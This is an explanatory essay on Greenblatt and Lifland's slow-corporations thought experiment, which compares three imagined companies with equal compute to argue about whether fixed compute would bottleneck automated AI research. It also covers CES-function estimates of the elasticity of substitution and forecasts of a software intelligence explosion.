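# Greenblatt and Lifland's slow-corporations argument about compute limits on automated AI research

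## Why might fixed compute limit what automated AI researchers can do?

The slow-corporations argument is a thought experiment about how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published it in May 2025 as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, with writing help from the forecaster Eli Lifland. A common objection to forecasts of runaway AI progress is that automated researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas on. The argument challenges this objection by comparing three imagined companies with equal computing power but very unequal researchers.

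AI companies improve their systems by training models with more computing power ("compute") or by finding better software. Here, as in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), "software" covers the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished model. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, with wide uncertainty.

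Finding those gains takes research labour (thinking and engineering) and compute for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other exploratory work. They find a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

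Automating AI research means handing the labour to AI systems, and a good deal of this has already happened. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. The figures also show that the share of its R&D work that AI did on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August of that year. Full automation would replace every remote worker involved in the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's, one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

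Better AI would then do better AI research, which would produce still better AI without new hardware. If that loop keeps accelerating, it becomes what Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

Fixed compute might limit automated AI researchers because machine learning is an empirical subject. Researchers can't tell whether a new training method will help a large model without training models with it. A million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could prepare experiments far faster than the chips could run them. They could also design each experiment better, but only up to a point. Progress would then slow, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further gain takes more experiments than the last. Davidson states the sceptic's case in roughly these terms in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025),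 though he is not persuaded by it.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, as a toy example from Eth and Davidson shows. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in six weeks and progress speeds up. In general, progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

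Eth and Davidson estimate from historical data that this number is roughly 1 to 4. But compute was growing fast in those years, and some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from the added chips. Each increase in hardware scale may also have made new easy ideas available, which wouldn't happen with a fixed stock of chips. To account for constant hardware, they lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2. The threshold falls within that range, so even Eth and Davidson, who are sympathetic to the explosion, treat compute as a reason it might fail.

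### Erdil and Barnett's version

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made an economic version of the objection in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The piece appeared in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Posts in the newsletter express their authors' views, not necessarily the institute's. Erdil and Barnett mainly argued that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy, and they addressed the research feedback loop as one reason to doubt this.

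Greenblatt and Lifland grant that a "software-only singularity" would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input, but they don't believe it is. Among the software fields whose history they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each currently around 3-4x a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but concede that it doesn't show how far research effort could substitute for them. They should probably concede more, because the number of researchers may have grown quickly too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at the leading labs also grew two- to threefold a year. Since staff and compute have been growing together, comparing growth rates can't separate their effects on software progress.

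The effect of fixed compute therefore depends heavily on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the use of the other; if σ is above 1, they are substitutes. Erdil and Barnett say there is "no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about" for AI research.

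Erdil and Barnett therefore borrow an estimate from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. At that value, if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise capital per worker by about 7%. Erdil and Barnett claim that complementarity this strong would be enough to make any software-only singularity fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

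The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 instead of the earlier 0.7. It relies mainly on a census of more than 180,000 US plants and compares plants in high-wage and low-wage places. Within individual plants, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is only 0.3 to 0.5. The figure for the whole sector is higher because some business also shifts to capital-heavy plants where wages are high.

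Erdil and Barnett also make a looser argument that software libraries, labour-saving lab equipment and, recently, language models have automated large parts of research without causing an explosion of scientific progress. They made this observation in early 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still judged that the feedback loop in AI research was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was getting stronger. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low in quality and accept that AI research might be an unusual case with an elasticity of 1 or more, but by default they consider a software-only singularity unlikely.

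Direct evidence does not clearly favor either side. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the first estimate for AI research itself, found that compute and research labor are strong substitutes under one model and strong complements under another. Chan and colleagues still call the evidence on compute mixed.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

Erdil and Barnett do not show the steps from 0.7 to the fizzle. Davidson tries to reconstruct them with the CES function, a standard formula for output from two inputs whose elasticity of substitution stays constant (hence the initials). With equal weights on the inputs it reads

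Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For AI research, K is compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, with all three set to 1 today. Using equal weights assumes that, at present, either 1% more compute or 1% more labour would speed progress up by half a per cent. Davidson thinks that is about right, since companies currently spend heavily on both.

If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. That leaves only ½ in the bracket, so the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4 this is 0.5^(−2.5), or just under 6, so no number of researchers, however clever, could make progress more than about six times faster than it is now. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32. At ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes √(KL), which has no ceiling as labour grows.

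The formula also gives the pace on the way up, as a multiple of today's:

| ρ | σ | Labour ×10 | Labour ×1,000 | Labour ×100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of 5, though Davidson gets 6 because of rounding. The bottom of Oberfield and Raval's range, 0.5, gives a ceiling of 2. Anyone who accepts applying their estimates to AI research should therefore be more pessimistic about automated research than Erdil and Barnett were.

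The reconstruction has a gap, and Davidson says he isn't sure where "less than an order of magnitude" comes from. The ceiling limits how fast software improves, but Erdil and Barnett were talking about how much it improves in total. At a steady six times today's pace, software that now gets 3x more efficient each year would gain a factor of ten in about four months, so the ceiling alone does not produce their result. It comes closer if "fizzle" means that progress stops accelerating. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the pace today but less than 0.3% once labour has grown tenfold. By then, the rising difficulty of finding ideas could well outweigh the effect of the extra researchers.

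### Davidson's case against borrowing from factories

Davidson mostly disputes the value of ρ. He points out that economists estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automation would raise research labour by several orders of magnitude with compute fixed. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. Oberfield and Raval's work supports his objection, since their sector-wide elasticity describes only the first-order response to a change in relative prices, and they neither assume nor derive a formula for the sector's total output. The predicted ceiling on output at infinite labour comes from the CES formula, and no factory has operated near it.

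The estimates also vary widely. Davidson had heard of values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply a ceiling of about 2 to about 100. Oberfield and Raval's own literature review includes economy-wide elasticities of 1.25 and above, at which there would be no ceiling.

He adds that long-run estimates tend to be higher, and that the Cobb-Douglas case fits long-run growth well. His explanation, taken from the economist Chad Jones, is that a sudden influx of workers can't do much with the existing machines, but given time firms invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, in which case the long-run estimates would apply almost immediately.

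This reply is weaker than it looks against the number Erdil and Barnett chose. Wage gaps between American localities persist for decades, so Oberfield and Raval's range already reflects long-run choices among existing technologies. They do find that the elasticity moves towards 1, though never past it, if technology itself adapts to the change in prices. That shift is in the direction Davidson's argument requires, but any elasticity below 1 still leaves a ceiling when compute is fixed.

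Factory data also don't cover workers who become much smarter or think much faster, and Davidson expects both to matter a lot in research. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much a company would speed up if everyone there were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median answer was sixfold. Eight estimates are weak evidence, but they are about AI research rather than manufacturing.

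Davidson lists his reasons in roughly ascending order of importance, and one of the most important is that a low ceiling seems implausible. A ceiling of 6 means that trillions of maximally superintelligent researchers working in today's companies could not make progress seven times as fast as it is now. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. With so much labour, a company could test ideas in smaller models, stop failing experiments early and tune every layer of its software. A washing-machine factory has far less room for such improvements. The company might also turn to methods that need few large experiments, such as better tools around existing models. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments, unless only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter.

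A sceptic could fairly answer that an intuition about the maximum speed is just an intuition about ρ stated differently. Davidson partly concedes this, saying that someone could accept a low maximum speed and defend it, and that trying to do so would be worthwhile.

He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, he argues, compute bottlenecks make little difference while labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, and matter only beyond that. The table supports this less well, because with a thousand times the labour, progress runs at 10 times today's pace at one end of his range and 32 times at the other.

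Davidson estimates a 10-40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines the explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year, with no additional hardware. At the current rate of 3-4x a year, software would take about 8 to 10.5 years to improve that much, so the explosion requires progress to average at least eight times its current pace. That is possible if the ceiling on the speed-up is 32, but not if it is 6.

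## How does the slow-corporations argument work?

Greenblatt first made the argument in a comment on Davidson's April 2025 post for Forethought. He objected that the CES function would have given absurd answers from a different starting point. Suppose today's AI companies had all their chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as their median employee but thinks ten times slower. In that case, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Yet today's companies, with a few thousand human researchers, surely make progress far more than a few times faster than Bob would.

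Davidson didn't find the Bob example convincing, because a company with only Bob would have more chips than it could use. Labour would obviously be the scarce input, so nobody would start by giving the two inputs equal weight.

He had more trouble with Greenblatt's other example, a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens whose brains work ten times slower than human brains. The aliens' best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company would be much slower than OpenAI, maybe ten times slower, partly because the aliens think more slowly and partly because they are less able. By symmetry, a company whose employees think ten times faster than people and all match OpenAI's best researchers should be perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. He wrote that it would be surprising if better researchers stopped making a company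 faster at exactly OpenAI's current level.

### The three companies

In the May 2025 post, Greenblatt and Lifland replace the aliens with three companies that have very different amounts of research labour but the same total compute. They measure compute in H100-years, the work that one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
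| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The different lengths of time stand for different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company with one calendar year and 10 million chips, like NormalCorp, but with AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people. SlowCorp's week likewise stands for a year of work by people who think 50 times slower. The number of chips in the table varies only to keep total compute equal.

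NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. By Greenblatt's estimate of OpenAI's resources in May 2025, it has roughly 17 to 33 times as much compute as OpenAI had then. About 300 of its 4,000 employees are experienced AI researchers and engineers, and it might employ a fifth of the best thousand people in the field. Most of the others are closer to typical tech workers, the best the company could find while hiring aggressively for a few years. SlowCorp's employees are all at the median, and Greenblatt thinks losing the people above it matters more than losing those below it.

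Multiplying headcount by time gives about 15 researcher-years of work at SlowCorp, 4,000 at NormalCorp and 10 million at AutomatedCorp. Each researcher-year comes with about 650,000 H100-years of compute at SlowCorp, 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. The sceptic's worry is that AutomatedCorp has so little compute per researcher-year. One commenter on the post said the natural comparison was with a company that had more people and more time to think between experiments, and suspected that the returns to longer thinking fall off quite steeply.

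### From SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. The three companies have equal total compute, so any difference in their progress comes from their research labour.
2. SlowCorp would achieve so little that NormalCorp could match it in at most about a tenth of its year, or five weeks. NormalCorp is therefore at least ten times faster.
3. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Time again rises 50-fold, headcount rises 50-fold instead of fivefold, and the researchers are again better.
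4. Nothing is special about the amount of research labour that companies happen to have now, so a step up of similar size should bring a similar gain.
5. AutomatedCorp should therefore make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

The companies have equal compute by construction. The table mostly shows how large the steps between them are, though researcher quality rises in a different way in each step. The tenfold gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is a guess about a company that nobody has ever run. The whole inference depends on the assumption that the present level of labour isn't special.

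Greenblatt doesn't derive the figure of 20 either, but a rough calculation shows it fits his other guess. If we ignore quality, NormalCorp has 250 times as much labour as SlowCorp (50 × 5). If that makes it ten times faster, and progress rises with a fixed power of labour, the power is about 0.42. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, and 2,500 to the power of 0.42 is about 26. Greenblatt's best guess of 20 is lower, which allows for somewhat weaker returns to labour between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. The calculation doesn't justify using a fixed power, which is the assumption of symmetry in mathematical form.

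An older forecast gives a similar number. Greenblatt took AutomatedCorp's headcount and speed more or less from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and says his own estimates come out close. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for that scenario, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and that the company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such a system would make algorithmic progress 25 times faster than without AI help. They base this most heavily on surveys that put hypothetical scenarios to AI researchers. The agreement with Greenblatt's 20 is worth little as confirmation, since Lifland worked on both pieces and the forecast carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

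Greenblatt and Lifland point out at the start that the argument also works in reverse. Someone might believe that experiments drive progress almost regardless of who plans them, so that 800 median researchers with a week to think would do nearly as well as NormalCorp. That person should expect little acceleration from AutomatedCorp, and the thought experiment gives them no reason to change their mind.

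The argument is aimed at people who believe both that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly better than NormalCorp. These beliefs can be consistent, for example under a CES function with a low ρ. But anyone who holds both has to explain why the benefits of extra research labour run out at about the amount human companies have today.

### What the comparison holds fixed

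Taken literally, the table gives AutomatedCorp an advantage that no real company would have. With 50 years, it could devote five of them to a single training run on 50,000 chips. A real company with one calendar year would have to fit the same run into about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be split among that many chips. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore both this advantage and SlowCorp's opposite problem of spreading its work over 500 million chips.

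One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post found that hard to do. Ten times as many chips generally won't make a training run ten times faster, because moving data between them takes time, and this was the main influence on the commenter's intuition about SlowCorp. The commenter therefore proposed a second SlowCorp with the same 800 people but AutomatedCorp's hardware, 200,000 chips running for 50 years. Each employee works one four-hour session a year, for a total of 200 hours, and the chips run experiments between sessions. The commenter thought this company would get much more done than the original SlowCorp, but much less than AutomatedCorp.

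Greenblatt replied that SlowCorp could have 10 million imaginary chips that are like H100s but do each step of a calculation 50 times faster, while AutomatedCorp's 10 million chips would do each step 50 times slower. A training run that takes NormalCorp 100 days would then take SlowCorp two days, so every company could fit the same runs into the time it has. The commenter answered that SlowCorp would also need its networks, data collection from websites and deliveries of parts to be 50 times faster. Greenblatt doubted that these matter much to a year of AI progress, though he was less sure about data collection. The commenter agreed that readers should set all such delays aside, but couldn't do so when imagining SlowCorp, which has only one week.

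This weakens the guess on which the argument rests, but it doesn't break the argument, because the imaginary chips remove the difference in hardware. A reader who pictures half a billion chips and a one-week deadline may conclude that SlowCorp would fail for reasons unrelated to a shortage of researchers. The original alien company avoids this problem because it has ordinary chips and an ordinary calendar, and only its employees are slow. Greenblatt's tenfold guess is easier to judge in that form, where 800 median researchers spend a year with NormalCorp's chips and each does a normal week's work.

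Greenblatt also assumes that running AutomatedCorp's researchers takes only a fifth of its compute. Over the calendar year, each of the 200,000 AI researchers uses about 10 of the 10 million chips, which leaves 40 chips per researcher for everything else. One H100 could then run five such researchers at human speed, so they would use about as much computation per second of thought as a human brain. Greenblatt puts a second of human thought at 10^14 to 10^15 arithmetic operations, which an H100 performs in between a tenth of a second and a full second. A second of the AI's thought would take it a fifth of a second. He imagines that training was far less efficient, taking about 10^28 operations, at least ten thousand times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime.

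The algorithms that let AutomatedCorp run its researchers on little compute would also reduce the compute its experiments need. Greenblatt suggests that it could train a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, in a week on 100 H100s. At that rate, the four-fifths of its compute not used to run researchers could train more than four million such models a year. AutomatedCorp is therefore less limited in its experiments than one would expect from its single H100-year per researcher-year, provided it can learn something from models of that size about the much larger ones it wants to build.

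Greenblatt's last stipulation is that the company has largely solved the problem of its AI systems having similar ideas. Copies of one model tend to think alike, so a group of them could do worse than a group of people even if each copy matched the best human researcher. A commenter doubted that AI agents would explore well enough to notice what they were all overlooking. Greenblatt replied that this seemed to reject the premise that the AI systems are as good as the best human researchers. He conceded that the first systems to fully automate AI research may be less flexible than those researchers and worse at noticing patterns, and make up for it with speed and knowledge.

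The first fully automated company might have fewer and slower AI researchers than AutomatedCorp if they need a lot of compute to think well. Greenblatt says AutomatedCorp can represent a company some time later, once the cost of running them has fallen, which he expects to happen quickly. His 20-fold guess therefore applies to that later time, not to the day automation is complete.

### From a speed-up to an explosion

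Greenblatt considers the size of this speed-up the most important point of disagreement about whether automated research would make AI progress much faster. If it is above 20x, he thinks it would be "somewhat hard" not to get at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year of such systems appearing. This assumes that they appear before 2032 and that the company pushes ahead at full speed without outside obstacles.

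Three is much less than 20 partly because the 20 applies only to algorithms. Overall progress also comes from building and using more chips, which AI researchers can't speed up nearly as quickly. The pace of algorithmic progress may also fall during the year as good ideas become harder to find.

Even so, a few years' worth of progress in a single year could be a very large change. Greenblatt gives the example of AI research becoming fully automated four years after o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model when he wrote. Four years of progress would then have taken AI from o3 to systems that can replace the best human researchers, and another four years' worth might take it far beyond that. He infers that if full automation comes soon, progress after it is likely to be faster too.

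A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so a large initial speed-up is not enough. Software efficiency now doubles every six months. Suppose AutomatedCorp starts 20 times faster, so that its first doubling takes nine days. If each later doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, with only twice as many researchers to do it, each takes twice as long. The next four would take 18, 37, 73 and 146 days, and the sixth would take almost ten months, longer than a doubling takes now. In its first year, AutomatedCorp would gain about five doublings, equivalent to two and a half years of software progress at today's rate, whereas Davidson's definition of an explosion requires nearly 17 doublings.

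These returns, half a doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, match the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware. They would leave the company short of the three years Greenblatt predicts, so his prediction assumes better returns. At one doubling of efficiency per doubling of effort, the 20-fold pace would hold steady.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers with fixed hardware would take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human. Their median is 19 years, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. A steady 25-fold speed-up would cut 19 years to about nine months and 380 years to about 15 years. Their median dates for the two milestones are only four months apart because they expect the speed-up to grow towards 250-fold on the way.

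Greenblatt accepts that diminishing returns could overwhelm a large initial speed-up. But in a reply beneath his post with Lifland, he says that anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be more than 15 times faster should consider a software intelligence explosion likely.

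## Is adding research labour the mirror image of removing it?

Adding research labour need not mirror removing it, as a calculation with the CES function shows. The calculation is an illustration that neither Greenblatt nor Davidson makes. It leaves out researcher quality and counts someone who thinks 50 times faster as 50 times as much labour. Extra people count for less, because a team five times the size rarely does five times the work. Economists often allow for this with a parallelization exponent. The factor by which headcount grows, raised to this exponent, gives the factor by which useful labour grows, so an exponent of 1 means no loss and 0 means no gain.

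Greenblatt and Lifland say their headcounts roughly amount to assuming an exponent of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. On those figures, NormalCorp has about 154 times as much labour as SlowCorp (50 × 5^0.7), and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much as NormalCorp (50 × 50^0.3). The two steps in labour are almost the same size. With equal weights, and with NormalCorp's compute and labour both set to 1, the steps in the pace of progress are:

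| ρ | NormalCorp's pace relative to SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp's pace relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12x | 13x |
| −0.2 | 23x | 7x |
| −0.4 | 37x | 4x |

The two beliefs that the argument targets can both be true, because a lower ρ makes SlowCorp worse off and AutomatedCorp less impressive. So a reader's feeling that SlowCorp would be hopeless is not in itself a reason to doubt compute bottlenecks.

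The lopsided rows depend on the equal weights, which assume that 1% more compute and 1% more labour would now help equally. If labour were still much scarcer than compute, AutomatedCorp would gain far more before compute limited it.

### Are today's inputs balanced?

Greenblatt and Lifland use the example of a farm that grows wheat from land and water to explain why adding labour might not mirror removing it. With a hundredth of the water, the farm would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the water wouldn't help much. Similarly, a company that divides its budget sensibly between chips and salaries should get the same gain from the last dollar spent on either. SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp both depart from that balance, which could hurt SlowCorp more than it helps AutomatedCorp.

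Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, for two reasons. The first is that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees, so the level of human ability isn't specially chosen. This is a weak reply, because a company that can't change how fast its people think can still buy chips until compute and labour balance.

The other reason is that the compute used in machine-learning research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and labour and compute have apparently both stayed useful throughout. The range in which neither is a severe bottleneck therefore can't be very narrow.

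In his comment on Davidson's note, Greenblatt guesses that effective research labour has grown by perhaps two orders of magnitude over the same period, after allowing for coordination losses. The ratio of compute to labour would then have risen about 100,000-fold. If the inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.4, adding 1% more labour in 2012 would have sped progress up by only about 0.01%. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that extra researchers would have added almost nothing then. At ρ = −0.2 the gain would have been 0.09%, which is low but much easier to accept. The history is therefore stronger evidence against severe bottlenecks than against mild ones. Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

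Supposing that the inputs were balanced a few years ago doesn't help the sceptic either. Greenblatt points out that companies had about a hundredth of the compute three or four years before he wrote, and that more labour would surely have helped them even then. A hundredfold rise in compute raises the formula's ceiling a hundredfold. If labour had stayed constant since then, adding more now could speed up progress by up to about 145 times, even with ρ = −0.4.

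A commenter replied that the changing ratio of compute to labour is weak evidence by itself, because the relative price of the two has also changed by many orders of magnitude. Companies would buy more compute per researcher as chips got cheaper unless the two were perfect complements, so measuring substitution requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in price. This is right, but the sceptic must still defend what the formula predicts about spending. At an elasticity of 0.7, a thousandfold fall in the relative price of compute would raise compute per researcher about 126-fold and cut spending on compute, relative to salaries, to an eighth of its former level. Greenblatt had already called the formula's prediction of a shrinking share for compute "very false". The sceptic could answer that better tools have made each researcher more productive, or that the scarce input is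 large experiments, which haven't become cheap.

The most general argument for symmetry again involves Greenblatt and Lifland's slow aliens, who think 50 times slower than people, have researchers only as good as our median, and own about as much compute as we do. These aliens could invent the same three companies and worry about the same bottleneck, except that our NormalCorp would be their AutomatedCorp.

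If they also had SlowCorp's headcount and assumed that their own inputs were balanced, they would conclude, at ρ = −0.4, that labour like ours could make them only about four times faster. The same formula balanced at our position gives a gap of 37 times, so the two estimates can't both be right. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect about the same gain from each step unless we have some reason to think our position is special and theirs isn't.

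Greenblatt makes a similar point with his example of a lone researcher, Bob. He also gives a reverse case for compute, in which a company has today's employees but its only computer is a man with an abacus. The company's economists could use the formula to argue that chips doing 10^15 operations a second would make AI progress only about four times faster.

Davidson answers that we do have a reason. AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to useless at the margin. By contrast, the company with the abacus would have no use for another researcher, nor Bob for another chip. The slow aliens wouldn't have time to write the code for all the experiments their chips could run. Davidson concedes that it might be "a weird empirical coincidence" if labour helped up to our level and not much further, but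 says we could still observe it.

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for evidence like his. They accept that an analysis of labour and compute could break the symmetry if it didn't apply equally well to the aliens, but they doubt anyone could do such an analysis reliably without experiments that vary the amount of labour. High pay is also an imperfect measure of what a researcher adds. One commenter suggested that famous hires help to attract investors, and that even a small lead over rivals is worth a lot of profit.

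A larger problem with Davidson's answer is that demand for both inputs suggests they are roughly balanced but doesn't reveal ρ. The table shows that balance doesn't support the sceptic's case if ρ = 0. At that value, 1% more compute adds 0.5% to the pace at any ratio of inputs, so the aliens would want chips as much as we do. At ρ = −0.4, they would still gain about 0.12% from 1% more compute, so they might want some even then.

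The argument then depends on how useful more chips would be to the aliens. Davidson thinks they would be useful, because the aliens could search automatically through network designs and run every experiment at large scale. Evolution, after all, produced intelligence by trial and error with almost no thought. He considers the aliens probably the strongest argument even against a more careful version of the bottleneck. He doesn't consider it devastating, because a sceptic could insist that the aliens would have no use for more chips.

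### A company dropped into the wrong world

SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each employee. One commenter on the post wondered what anyone would do with them, and expected the company to "flounder and die immediately". AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of labour to compute. That ratio has changed enormously since AlexNet, but the field had more than a decade to adapt, whereas SlowCorp has to adapt at once.

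A SlowCorp that had always had few, slow researchers would use many more chips in parallel for its largest training runs and finish them in a day. It would have put much more effort into automating the choice of training settings, which people now do partly by hand. It would also have discovered a year or two earlier that models do better when they use more compute to answer each question. The commenter thought this company would still be slower than today's, but couldn't guess by how much.

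According to the objection, SlowCorp is slow for two reasons: it lacks labour, which AutomatedCorp has in abundance, and its methods don't suit its resources. The second reason has no mirror image, because AutomatedCorp's methods wouldn't suit its resources either. However, AutomatedCorp has 50 years of thinking time to fix its methods, and Davidson also expects fast AI researchers to adapt quickly.

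The fair comparison is therefore with a SlowCorp that has already adapted, and Greenblatt's guess of a tenfold slowdown is harder to defend for that company. If it ran at a fifth of NormalCorp's pace instead of a tenth, the same reasoning would make AutomatedCorp only about five times faster than NormalCorp, ignoring researcher quality.

A one-week deadline adds a smaller distortion of the same kind. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so they may get more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest ignoring this lost time or giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. They note that 50 years might likewise be more than 50 times as good as one year, but they expect the shortage of time to hurt SlowCorp more than the extra time helps AutomatedCorp.

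### Better researchers

The worked example left out researcher quality, which also changes asymmetrically. SlowCorp loses everyone better than its median researcher, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best researchers and raises everyone else to about their level. If a handful of excellent people provide most of a company's good ideas, losing them would be disastrous, but having 200,000 of them might add much less than one would expect from the headcount.

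Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this and describe a more symmetrical version. In that version, every researcher at SlowCorp would be worse by the gap between the best few and the median, and every researcher at AutomatedCorp would be better by the same amount, so its best would be well above any human. They chose the simpler version partly because readers have some idea of what the best human researchers can do and because they expect the first automated companies to be closer to the simpler version.

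The main evidence on the size of the quality effect is the survey of eight researchers that Davidson cites. It was conducted between November 2024 and March 2025 by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a staff whose members were all as good as the best researcher to work about four times as fast as a staff of median researchers, but the median response was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25.

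That figure covers the full change from SlowCorp's staff to AutomatedCorp's. Real companies already employ some of the best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that going from today's mix to an all-best staff would give about 2.5x, with a range of 1.25 to 5. Since 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, they in effect assume that quality matters equally in both directions. But if the best few people matter most, more of the 6.25 comes from the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp gives less than 2.5x.

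Multiplying the speed-ups in the table by 2.5 would raise AutomatedCorp's 4x at ρ = −0.4 to about 10x. But the formula's maximum at that ρ is just under 6x, however able the researchers are. A sceptic could accept the survey result for today's companies and still expect better researchers to add little once labour was abundant, a case the respondents weren't asked about.

### How many researchers can work at once?

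AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work. One commenter suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than Greenblatt's twentyfold one.

Greenblatt and Lifland had tried to allow for this when they chose the headcounts. Greenblatt replied to the commenter that even with an exponent of 0.4, around the harshest he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times faster, which matters much more than the larger headcount.

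The worked example supports him. If the extra researchers contributed nothing, AutomatedCorp's speed-up would fall from 13x to 7x at ρ = 0, and from 4.2x to 3.5x at ρ = −0.4. The choice of ρ affects the speed-up more than the penalty for a large staff does.

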